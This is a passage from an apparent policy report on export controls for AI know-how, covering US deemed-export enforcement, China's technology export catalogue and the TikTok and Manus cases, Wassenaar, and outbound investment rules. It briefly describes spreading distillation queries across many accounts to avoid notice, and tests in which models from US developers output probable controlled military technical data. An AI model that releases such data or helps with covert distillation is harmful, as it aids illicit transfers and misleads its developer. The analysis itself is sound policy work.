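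An employee in an overseas office can read a memo on the company's server without copying it. The server log records who opened the file, but not whether they were doing their job or learning the method for a rival. Under an export control, the company would need a licence to give a Chinese employee in London access. An auditor could check compliance by checking the citizenship of everyone who can open the file, so the licence requirement is one of the easier rules to enforce.

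A conversation at a whiteboard may leave no record. The deemed-export rule covers it, but BIS would normally learn of it only from someone who was in the room.

Export rules and trade secret law both restrict what an engineer who changes jobs may tell the new employer. The job change is often public, but to enforce those restrictions, investigators would have to learn what the engineer said. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also gives the Bureau of Industry and Security power over some services that Americans perform abroad, even when they export nothing. That power would not reach a Chinese citizen who had returned to China.

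A published paper can hint at a method without describing it. Suppose a company reports how many chips it used to train a new model and that training took 60 days. A rival that expected training to take 90 days on that many chips could infer that the company had found a way to save a third of the computation. Publishing these figures breaks no export rule, and only the company's own reviewers could have stopped it.

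### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without learning the methods used to build it. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each would cost $20,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. If the developer spread the questions over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would send ten a day, as an ordinary customer might.

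The company that runs the model has the logs and is best placed to see the pattern. Its main legal tool is its contract with customers, since distillation is not in itself illegal. A licence requirement for the compute-saving method would not help, because the rival gets some of the abilities the method helped to produce without ever receiving the method.

American developers have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models. OpenAI, for example, has accused DeepSeek of this. Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

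It is hard to say how much Chinese laboratories have gained from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of their progress, because a laboratory still needs chips, a base model and training know-how to make use of the copied answers. But if it explains a large part, a control on techniques would leave an important source of that progress unrestricted.

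Models can also output controlled information directly. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. When asked straightforward questions, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

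One article argues that when a model reveals controlled know-how to a foreign user, the developer is the exporter and could face civil penalties even if the user tricked the model. The same problem arises with foreign staff inside a laboratory. If a company let an internal AI assistant read its research files, the assistant could explain a compute-saving method to a Chinese engineer who had never opened those files. Unlike a talk at a whiteboard, this exchange could leave a complete transcript if the company saved it.

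### How much BIS can investigate

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Of this, $122 million went to the enforcement unit, which has 299 positions for agents and analysts, 25 of them overseas. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that these resources were "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports an average load of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. BIS has a reason to emphasize its workload when requesting money, but an agent with that load has little time to investigate conversations between engineers.

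The licensing workload at BIS has grown faster than its licensing staff. GAO found that the licensing unit had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, and some of those people write rules instead of reviewing applications. BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase from about 114 per position to 174. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

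In 2025 the number fell to about 30,500, and the average application took 62 days. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, compared this with 38 days in 2023 and said the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. But in its annual report the agency put the 2024 average at 60 days and attributed some of the 2025 delay to a 43-day government shutdown. By these figures, most of the slowdown happened before the current administration took office.

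Some applications take much longer than the average. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an industry survey by the US-China Business Council, reports some pending for one to two years. Even the average wait is slightly longer than the 60 days the company needs to train a model with its new method.

### How investigators find cases

BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year. Most of the cases it lists involve goods, such as pistols smuggled to Mexico and aircraft parts sent to Russia. BIS describes none of them as a deemed export, though one defendant passed Air Force technical data to a foreign national.

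The best-known conviction for sharing knowledge with foreign students is much older. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma to control the flight of drones. In 2008 a jury convicted him of illegally exporting military technical data. He had given two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted material and had carried project documents to China. He received a four-year sentence, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2011.

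Prosecutors had unusually good evidence in the Roth case. The Air Force contract restricted the work, and the university's export-control officer had warned Roth about it, so he could not easily claim not to know the rules. Prosecutors also had documents and emails as evidence. They charged him under the law on arms exports, which covers military data, rather than under the EAR. To bring a similar case over the compute-saving method, prosecutors would first need a rule that clearly covered it.

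Company records were central to the largest recent case involving technology as well as goods. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, supplied a Chinese military university that used another name. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Cadence's legal team had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer, but exports to a related entity continued. In another case, the German company Bosch reported its own sales of sensors and software to Huawei to the authorities. It paid about $36 million, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure.

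These cases depended on organisations that kept records and employed people to read them. A leading AI laboratory could be just as helpful to investigators, but a small group of engineers who left to join a Chinese start-up would have no compliance department to report them.

### Deemed exports in the official figures

Counts from the early 2000s suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely refused deemed-export licences. In the 2001 fiscal year it approved 822 applications and rejected three, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. Most of the approvals let people from countries of concern work with advanced computing, electronics or communications technology. BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* gives 1,016 cases for the following year, and several agencies' Offices of Inspector General counted about 846 in 2003, or 7 percent of all applications. The high approval rate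 may mean that BIS was lenient, or that employers did not apply for people they expected it to refuse.

Auditors have worried more about employers who never apply for a licence. In 2001 the Commerce Department screened thousands of visa applications from abroad and found 160 possible cases of unlicensed deemed exports. It did not screen foreigners already in the country who were changing to a work visa, a group that would include many graduates joining AI companies. A decade later GAO found that Commerce was still not using immigration data to enforce the rule and had no programme to check whether licence holders met their security conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) found that Commerce did not use risk analysis to choose which universities to contact about the rule.

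The government has also chosen not to apply the rule in the area closest to AI methods. Since October 2022, companies have not needed a licence to release certain controlled technology for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the United States, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* explains. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) has warned that this exclusion could pose a significant risk. If BIS kept the exclusion for chips but required licences for AI methods, a company could show a Chinese engineer in the United States the design of an advanced chip without a licence, but would need one to teach the same engineer how to train a model on it.

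### What compliance would cost a laboratory

Organisations that handle controlled technology, such as universities and defence contractors, usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the material and how staff must protect it. For an AI laboratory, Just Security suggests logging the use of internal models, screening staff, restricting digital and physical access, training employees and auditing the results.

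The cost of complying depends mostly on how long foreign staff have to wait for licences. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who cost it $1 million a year each, and 150 of them are Chinese citizens without green cards. If every researcher spends ten of their 2,000 working hours a year on training and records, that costs $5 million. Six compliance officers at $300,000 each add $1.8 million. If the 150 are half as productive during a 62-day wait, the laboratory loses another $13 million. The total is about 2 percent of what it spends on researchers. If the wait were a year, it alone would cost $75 million, and the laboratory would probably move those people to other work.

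BIS would also have to process the applications. Just Security describes foreign nationals as a substantial part of the US AI workforce in key technical fields. The estimates below assume that 10,000 people at the leading laboratories need to know controlled methods, that 15 percent of them are Chinese citizens without green cards, and that 40 percent are foreign persons of any nationality. Each person needs a separate application.

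| Design of the rule | Applications a year | Share of BIS's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese staff need one licence for all listed methods, renewed every two years | 750 | 2.5 percent |
| Chinese staff need a new licence for each newly listed method, four times a year | 6,000 | 20 percent |
| All foreign staff need a new licence for each newly listed method, four times a year | 16,000 | 52 percent |

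BIS could manage the single-licence version, apart from an initial rush of 1,500 applications. At the 2023 rate of 174 applications per position, the middle version would need about 34 extra staff. The single-licence version would need fewer because officials would not examine each new method before an employee learned it. They would approve people, and the company would decide what those people could see.

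### Deterrence and delay

Supporters of controls can answer that most laws work without catching every violator. Companies with American customers have a lot to lose by breaking a rule, so their lawyers would forbid many transfers. On this view, a control succeeds if it makes Chinese laboratories wait longer and pay more for what they learn.

The Cadence case gives a rough idea of the incentives. The company paid about $140 million in penalties and forfeitures over exports worth $45 million. If the whole $45 million had been profit, a one-in-three chance of being caught would have deterred a company that cared only about money. If half had been profit, a one-in-six chance would have been enough. Investigators might catch violations that often when they involve contracts and payments, but are very unlikely to when they involve only conversations. The threat of prison also deters people who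 stay in the United States, but it has much less effect on someone who plans to spend the rest of their career in China.

Penalty totals are poor evidence that controls delay Chinese laboratories. Kessler points out that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large settlements can cause such a rise, and so could an increase in violations. American laboratories know when they discovered their methods, so officials could get better evidence by comparing those dates with the first sign of the same methods in Chinese papers, code or products. If Chinese laboratories still took about four months to match unlisted methods, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, but began taking eight months to match listed ones, the control might be working.

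The comparison could overstate the control's effect, because BIS would probably list the methods that are hardest to rediscover, which would spread more slowly anyway. Chinese laboratories might also hide what they had learned because of the control, which would look like delay from outside. Pay could provide a separate check. If Chinese companies began to offer much more for engineers who knew a listed method, but not for similar engineers who didn't, the control would probably have made that knowledge harder to get.

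## China's export controls on AI technology

China already has a public list of technologies, including AI techniques, that companies may not transfer abroad without permission. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) maintain this list, the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which has two parts. Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part, and they need a licence to export those in the restricted part, which is much longer. They can export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract.

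The catalogue covers far more than computing. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, a revision drafted in January 2025 removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added methods for extracting lithium and gallium. China controls military and dual-use goods under a separate system.

### How a company gets a licence

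Regulations on technology trade from 2001 set out the procedure. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had found the compute-saving method, the method was on the restricted list, and a German company wanted to license it. The laboratory would first apply to the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to review the request with science officials. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. The laboratory may begin substantive negotiations and sign a contract only after it receives this letter. It then submits the contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence.

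The two reviews add up to nine weeks, about the same as the 62 days BIS took on average to process an application in 2025. But Chinese officials can stop a deal before the parties have settled on a price, whereas an American exporter can agree on a deal before applying for a licence.

The regulations apply to technology that leaves China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including the sale of trade secrets and technical services. They are easier to apply to licences and takeovers than to casual conversations. Because they address transfers out of China, explaining a restricted method to a Canadian employee in Beijing would probably not count as an export, though it would under an American deemed-export rule.

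### The 2020 additions and TikTok

On 28 August 2020 the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added 23 restricted technologies, including speech synthesis, software that marks exams, and personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The last describes the system that chooses videos for users on TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business within 90 days, and Microsoft and Oracle were competing to buy it.

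The new entry was obviously relevant to TikTok, although it did not name the app and, read literally, would cover the recommendation software of most online shops. The day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, as saying that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend substantive negotiations, the stage of a deal that required a letter of intent. ByteDance said it would comply with the rules.

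American courts blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, and the 2020 sale never happened. When the Biden administration was pressing for a sale in March 2023, MOFCOM said that any sale would involve exporting technology and would still need the Chinese government's approval. In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the US business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. ByteDance then risked losing the US business unless it sold the algorithm, which it could not legally do without China's approval.

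In September 2025, after talks in Madrid, the US and China reached an agreement that a senior Chinese internet regulator said included licensing TikTok's algorithm and other intellectual property. The deal closed on 22 January 2026 and put the US app under a new joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 percent, and ByteDance owns 19.9 percent. Other investors, some of them connected to existing ByteDance shareholders, hold the remaining 35.1 percent.

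ByteDance still owns the algorithm. The joint venture uses it under licence, retrains it on data from American users and keeps it on Oracle's servers. A White House official said both governments had approved the transaction. Beijing had publicly described permission to license the algorithm, which is much narrower than permission to sell it.

The catalogue's effect is hard to separate from the wider bargaining between Washington and Beijing, which also involved tariffs and chips. The entry at least gave China a legal reason to refuse a full sale, and the final deal respected that restriction. The 2024 law forbids the US app and its former owner to cooperate in running a recommendation algorithm, so the licence made American critics doubt that the deal complied, although Trump had declared in September 2025 that it did.

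The entry did little to stop other companies from building similar systems. Instagram had launched Reels, its own short-video feed, in the United States three weeks before the catalogue changed. In 2022 ByteDance engineers published a paper on Monolith, a recommendation system that learns from users' behaviour almost in real time. A competitor could learn a good deal from that paper without buying anything. But the buyers of TikTok wanted a working system already tuned to its users, which required ByteDance's cooperation and Beijing's consent.

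### Meta and Manus

Beijing went further with Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis. A Chinese start-up launched it in March 2025, then moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for reportedly more than $2 billion.

MOFCOM announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. The company was by then legally Singaporean, but its founders were Chinese and had developed the product in China. In March the authorities reportedly barred two of them from leaving the country during the review. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that handles security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

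The final decision was therefore based on investment rules, and the catalogue was one of several tools officials could use. The case is still the clearest example of a government trying to keep AI know-how in the country by controlling the people who have it. BIS can require a licence before an American engineer gives certain help to a foreign company, but it cannot stop the engineer from leaving the country.

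Even if Meta returned the shares and the code, its engineers would still remember whatever the Manus team had taught them. The order probably mattered more as a warning to other founders who hoped that moving to Singapore would keep Beijing from interfering in a sale to an American company.

### What the October 2026 draft would control

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes AI entries on large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and on software that writes malicious code or finds security flaws. The financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), reports that the draft also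 covers methods of training large models.

The clearest account of the thresholds comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises it. The table combines this account with details from Yicai Global and from *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

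| Treatment in the draft | Main AI technologies and activities |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on "core data"; agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government affairs |
| Restricted, so a licence is needed | Large models that meet a size or performance test; models of any size trained on "important data"; agents above a set performance level; designs for certain stacked AI chips |
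| Eligible for automatic licensing | Open-source releases; computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; joint research abroad; work on international standards |
| Outside the controls | Access through apps, websites and programming interfaces; lightweight versions that run on a user's device; technology already public through open-source releases or papers |

Chinese law has separate categories for "important data" and the more sensitive "core data". A small model could therefore face a complete export ban because of its training data. The American entry for model weights had no test based on training data.

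A large model would be restricted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, if it had 2 trillion or more parameters (weights), or if it ranked in the world's top ten on certain measures. BIS chose the same training threshold for model weights in January 2025 and abandoned it in November 2026. Some products already exceed the parameter threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

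Using several tests closes a gap in the American entry, because a laboratory that used the compute-saving method to stay below the compute threshold could still have its model restricted for its size or ranking.

But a model's ranking depends on what other companies do. A model could be ninth when its developer starts negotiating with a foreign customer and twelfth when they sign. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the assessments concern performance, use or efficiency, and that the draft does not specify which rankings count. An official who wanted to control a particular model could therefore probably find a ranking on which it did well.

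### Deployment, access and publication

MOFCOM mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a bank in Brazil uses a Chinese model through a website, nothing is exported, because the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer may need a licence to install the same model on the bank's own computers. A Chinese company that runs the model in its own overseas cloud can use a simplified procedure.

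This is almost the reverse of the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which treated remote use of a model as an export. China's approach burdens ordinary customers much less, but it leaves models open to distillation.

The draft leaves some cases unclear. According to EconoTimes, researchers at large Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running a model on foreign-owned servers abroad. Many of them want to rent advanced chips they cannot import. If Beijing treated the use of such servers as an export, a laboratory might need Chinese permission to send its code to a data centre that already needed an American licence for its chips.

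If the Chinese laboratory publishes a paper on the compute-saving method, the technology is then outside the controls, as it would be under the EAR. However, the exemption is worded for technology that is already public, so it is less clear whether the laboratory could publish a restricted method for the first time without asking permission. The rules are clearer for open-source releases, which qualify for an automatic licence. Yuyuan Tantian described this as "immediate reporting and export", so the developer has to tell the government but should not have to wait.

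Beijing had considered stricter controls. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises reports from July 2026 that MOFCOM had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights. The October draft still allows these downloads. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed some of the AI entries after the first draft and accepted many of the companies' concerns.

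### A registration duty already in force

The ministries accepted public comments until 15 November, and the proposal was still a draft in early December. The previous revision took more than six months, from 2 January to 15 July 2025. At a similar pace, the final list would appear around the end of April 2027.

Part of the policy is already in effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies on MOFCOM's website before making them. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to a foreign entity or licenses it for use abroad, and when a foreign entity gains ownership or actual control of it. Companies must also register exports they had started but not completed.

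The control condition would apply to a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus if the technology were on the list. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warned that registration could affect investments, intellectual property deals and corporate transactions that people don't normally think of as technology exports.

Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October, six days after the duty began, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas. MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released, according to 财联社. Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the announcement mainly reassured customers that they could continue. Six days is very quick, but these are two of China's best-known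 AI companies, and the government wanted to show that the system worked. A small company whose request suited the government less might wait much longer.

### Beijing's reasons and other readings

MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. The ministry also cites AI-specific reasons, such as preventing misuse and keeping the technology under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the ministry's concern about systems that can write and alter malicious software on their own, and adds that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing.

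The misuse argument explains the entries on malicious code better than it explains the rest. A top-ten ranking for efficiency has little to do with danger, and a foreign criminal could still download an openly released model. Cui Fan, the professor who had advised ByteDance to consider pausing its talks in 2020, gave Global Times a more commercial reason, saying that updating the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

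Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing quoted by EconoTimes, thinks China wants to keep research and intellectual property at home and sell access abroad. The draft fits this view well, because it does not restrict online services but subjects changes of ownership to close scrutiny. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the proposal could be a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might retaliate.

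Some Chinese scholars call their country's management of the catalogue "weak", according to a summary of their research on the website Personal Learnings. They propose three tests, modelled on the American system, for deciding which technologies to restrict. The summary itself describes the catalogue as opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. American critics make roughly the same complaints about BIS.

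### What American supporters of controls could learn from it

The Chinese catalogue shows that a government can list AI techniques without defining them precisely. "Personalised recommendation" is about as broad as the fields in the 2018 American notice, which BIS used only to ask for comments. Chinese officials could put such a phrase into force because they decide how to apply it when a company seeks approval for a deal. They do not need wording that would survive a challenge like Bernstein's, because a company that disagrees has little chance of winning in court.

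This flexibility leaves companies uncertain. The founder of a Chinese AI start-up told Cailian Press (财联社) that smaller firms had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and had been conservative in much of their overseas business to avoid risk. The new thresholds may help these firms, but the ministry's view of the customer may matter more than meeting a numerical test.

In both the TikTok and Manus cases, the government knew about the transaction because it was large and public, and it could put pressure on people or companies in China. Neither would be true if an engineer described the compute-saving method to a friend at a foreign laboratory. The draft does little to stop ideas from spreading through papers and open-source releases, which is how Chinese laboratories share much of their work.

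An American version would therefore work best on sales, licences and takeovers. US courts would probably also let the government restrict those transfers most easily. But Congress would have to give BIS much of the discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*, and American companies would have to accept that officials could hold up a deal under an entry broad enough to cover much of the industry.

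## Allied controls and limits on outbound investment

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to American technology wherever it goes, but not normally to a method that researchers in London develop independently. A British laboratory that found its own version of the compute-saving method could explain it to a Chinese laboratory unless British law forbade this, so the United States needs other governments to restrict such sharing. A Chinese company might also learn from an American investor who buys a stake and helps run the business. The United States has tried to prevent this itself by restricting what American investors may buy.

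### How 42 states agree on a control

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main forum for common controls on dual-use technology. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, most European countries and Russia. A member proposes a control-list entry, technical experts from the member states discuss the wording during the year, and a plenary meeting in December adopts the entry if no member objects. Because the Arrangement cannot control anything directly, each government then puts the entry into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

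Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War body through which allies tried to keep technology from the Soviet bloc. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) dates COCOM to 1949. Attitudes had changed by 1993, when its members began negotiating a successor. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes an agreement to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology. Russia joined the new group, which gave it a veto.

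Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement to block several additions to the control lists, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The other members cannot easily remove Russia. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, Russia would not vote for its own expulsion and has reasons to stay, including the chance to veto proposals that might harm it. The group still makes smaller changes. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated the lists again that year.

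China is not a member, though it may apply. A diplomat told The Star that members such as Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan might disagree about an application, and a single objection would block it. If China joined, it could veto controls aimed at its own laboratories.

Even if Russia cooperated, this process would be awkward for a secret training method. To propose an entry for the compute-saving method, American officials would have to describe it to 41 other governments, including Russia's. A vaguer entry would leave the experts little to discuss.

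Two notes in the Wassenaar lists would also limit any AI entry. The General Technology Note exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain and most software sold through ordinary retail. Together they would exempt published papers and freely available training code. The basic research exemption, like the EU's, excludes work with a mainly practical goal, so it would probably not cover unpublished university research on cheaper training.

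### The three-year rule

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, when agencies identify an emerging technology under section 1758, the State Department must propose that the relevant international group control it. If the group has not added the technology to its control list within three years of the proposal, the agency responsible for the U.S. control may decide whether national security justifies keeping that control unilaterally.

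The control does not lapse automatically after three years, so Russia cannot use its veto to force the United States to drop it. But at Aschenbrenner's estimate of threefold improvement a year, ordinary training methods would be 27 times as efficient by then, and few people would still care about a secret method that had once saved a third of the computation.

### Matching lists without Russia

Governments that agree on a control can each adopt it separately. On 6 September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for this purpose, which CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes as the centre of a new framework. BIS requires a licence for certain emerging technologies but waives it for countries that have equivalent controls. This gives allied governments a commercial reason to match the American list, because their companies can then buy the items without waiting for a licence.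 By CSIS's count, Japan, Australia and nine European countries had already adopted or announced such controls.

The European Union has had to change how it adopts controls in order to take part. Its common list had largely followed what the international groups agreed, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar could hold up EU controls. In May 2024, Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed a plan to put the controls Russia was blocking into EU law. He also wanted "one set of uniform EU controls", since member states had begun to write their own. SIPRI reports that the EU and a growing number of states have now adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members had discussed.

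These matching controls cover quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and similar items, along with the technology for making them. They do not cover methods of training AI. The American entry for model weights, now removed, was unilateral.

If the compute-saving method were on a matching list, the American company could send its memo to its German research partner without a licence, but the partner would need German permission to send it on to China. A German company that found the method independently would need the same permission. Such a list would improve on a purely American control.

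Even when allies control the same technologies, their rules on sharing them with foreign nationals can differ. European export law generally has no equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a Chinese researcher in Munich could learn a controlled method from a colleague without a licence and later return home knowing it. Japan's rules are closer to the American ones. Since 2022 it has required licences for sharing controlled technology with some residents under strong foreign influence. An American company that had to keep Chinese staff in San Francisco away from a method might find it easier to do the work in Europe, as long as the method had not come from the United States.

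### Which countries' absence would matter

A country that doesn't join a control weakens it only if China could get the method from that country sooner than it could discover the method itself. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would need eight months to find the compute-saving method, a British laboratory four months and a Brazilian laboratory twelve. If the United States acted alone and the British laboratory was willing to sell, the control would delay China by four months. If Britain joined, the delay would rise to eight months. Adding Brazil would not lengthen it, because the Chinese laboratory would find the method before the Brazilian one did.

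Few countries have laboratories that could find such a method early. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. Researchers elsewhere can still think of a method and test it on small models, so skilled people matter as well as computing power.

Britain is probably the most important ally on this measure, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. France has the model developer Mistral, Canada has strong university groups in Montreal and Toronto, and several American companies employ researchers in Zurich. All four countries belong to Wassenaar, as do Japan, South Korea, Germany and India. Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates do not, though Israel and Singapore base much of their control lists on Wassenaar's. An agreement on AI methods among Wassenaar's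 current members except Russia would therefore miss some places with serious AI research. Singapore would also matter because Chinese AI companies have moved there.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic also cut off users in allied countries, which may have made their governments less willing to join controls on China. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises countries without a leading developer to protect themselves by using open models and pooling resources regionally. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a government that relied on them would be reluctant to join controls that might provoke Beijing into restricting downloads.

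### Money that comes with advice

The 2018 debate that produced the Export Control Reform Act also included proposals to restrict American investment in China. Congress weakened or dropped them, partly under pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). President Biden revived the idea with an executive order in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

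China has plenty of capital, so the case for the rule depends on what else American investors provide. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* calls these extras "intangible benefits", which include managerial help, prestige, easier access to markets and further finance, and introductions to other investors and to talented people. The list does not include technical knowledge, but a venture capitalist who has never trained a model may know an engineer who has and persuade them to join the company.

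The rule covers purchases of shares, joint ventures, new operations in China, some investments in foreign funds, and loans that give the lender a share of profits or a board seat. It exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares and fund investments of up to $2 million, because passive shareholders seldom advise companies. An investor's obligations in an AI deal depend on what the Chinese company is building. The table compares the current rule with the replacement the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

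| AI system the Chinese company develops | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | Investment prohibited | Prohibited |
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, but below the higher limits | Investor must notify the Treasury | Prohibited |
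| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Investor must notify the Treasury | Prohibited |
| Any other AI system | No restriction | Prohibited |

Under the current rule, an investor notifies the US Treasury within 30 days after completing a deal, so officials learn about it too late to stop it. The US government reviews some foreign purchases of American companies individually, but it does not review outbound investments this way. Investors must work out for themselves which category a deal falls into, and they cannot claim ignorance if they failed to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". The fine for a prohibited deal can reach twice its value, so a $20 million investment could bring a $40 million fine, and the Treasury can also order the investor to sell.

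The rule also applies to Americans who work for foreign funds. An American partner at a fund in Singapore may not direct an investment that would be illegal for an American fund. The partner can comply by taking no part in the decision, the documents or the negotiations. These conditions do not bar the partner from advising the Chinese company after the fund has invested.

This gap exists because the rule is based on IEEPA, an emergency-powers law that exempts exports of information. A commenter on the draft rule argued that the US Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks. The Treasury replied that it was regulating transactions, and that giving a company access to expertise or networks was not a transaction.

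The investment rule bars an American from buying shares in a leading Chinese laboratory but not from introducing it to good engineers. The American could also explain the compute-saving method for a fee, if the method's owner agreed and the EAR still did not require a licence. The Congressional Research Service notes that shares given as pay are exempt from the rule, so an American engineer could join the laboratory and receive stock. The EAR's rules on weapons and military intelligence would still apply to these people.

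The rule can still reduce the advice companies receive, because most investors have no reason to spend time helping a company in which they own no stake.

### The 2025 statute and the proposed ban

In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a statutory basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence authorisation law. The act lasts seven years. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered.

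US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) exempts contracts that are secondary to an investment, such as those for raw materials, but not contracts for "technology transfer or technical knowledge transfer". An investor therefore cannot exempt a training agreement by calling it incidental to a deal.

The act's list of covered transactions still does not include contracts to teach a method when no investment is involved. But after consulting Congress and the public, the Treasury can add other kinds of transaction that contribute to a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It could try to use this power against paid technical help, including the sales of training data that Dagher wants to stop. Congress put the new provisions in the Defense Production Act, so IEEPA's exemption for information may not limit them in the same way, though the First Amendment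 still would.

The Treasury published its proposed rule on 22 October 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the rule would ban investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, which the administration calls a "super intelligence system". It would also ban many investments in biotechnology. Wiseman and Tang report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The public can comment until 7 December. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the statute requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, and the existing rule stays in force until then.

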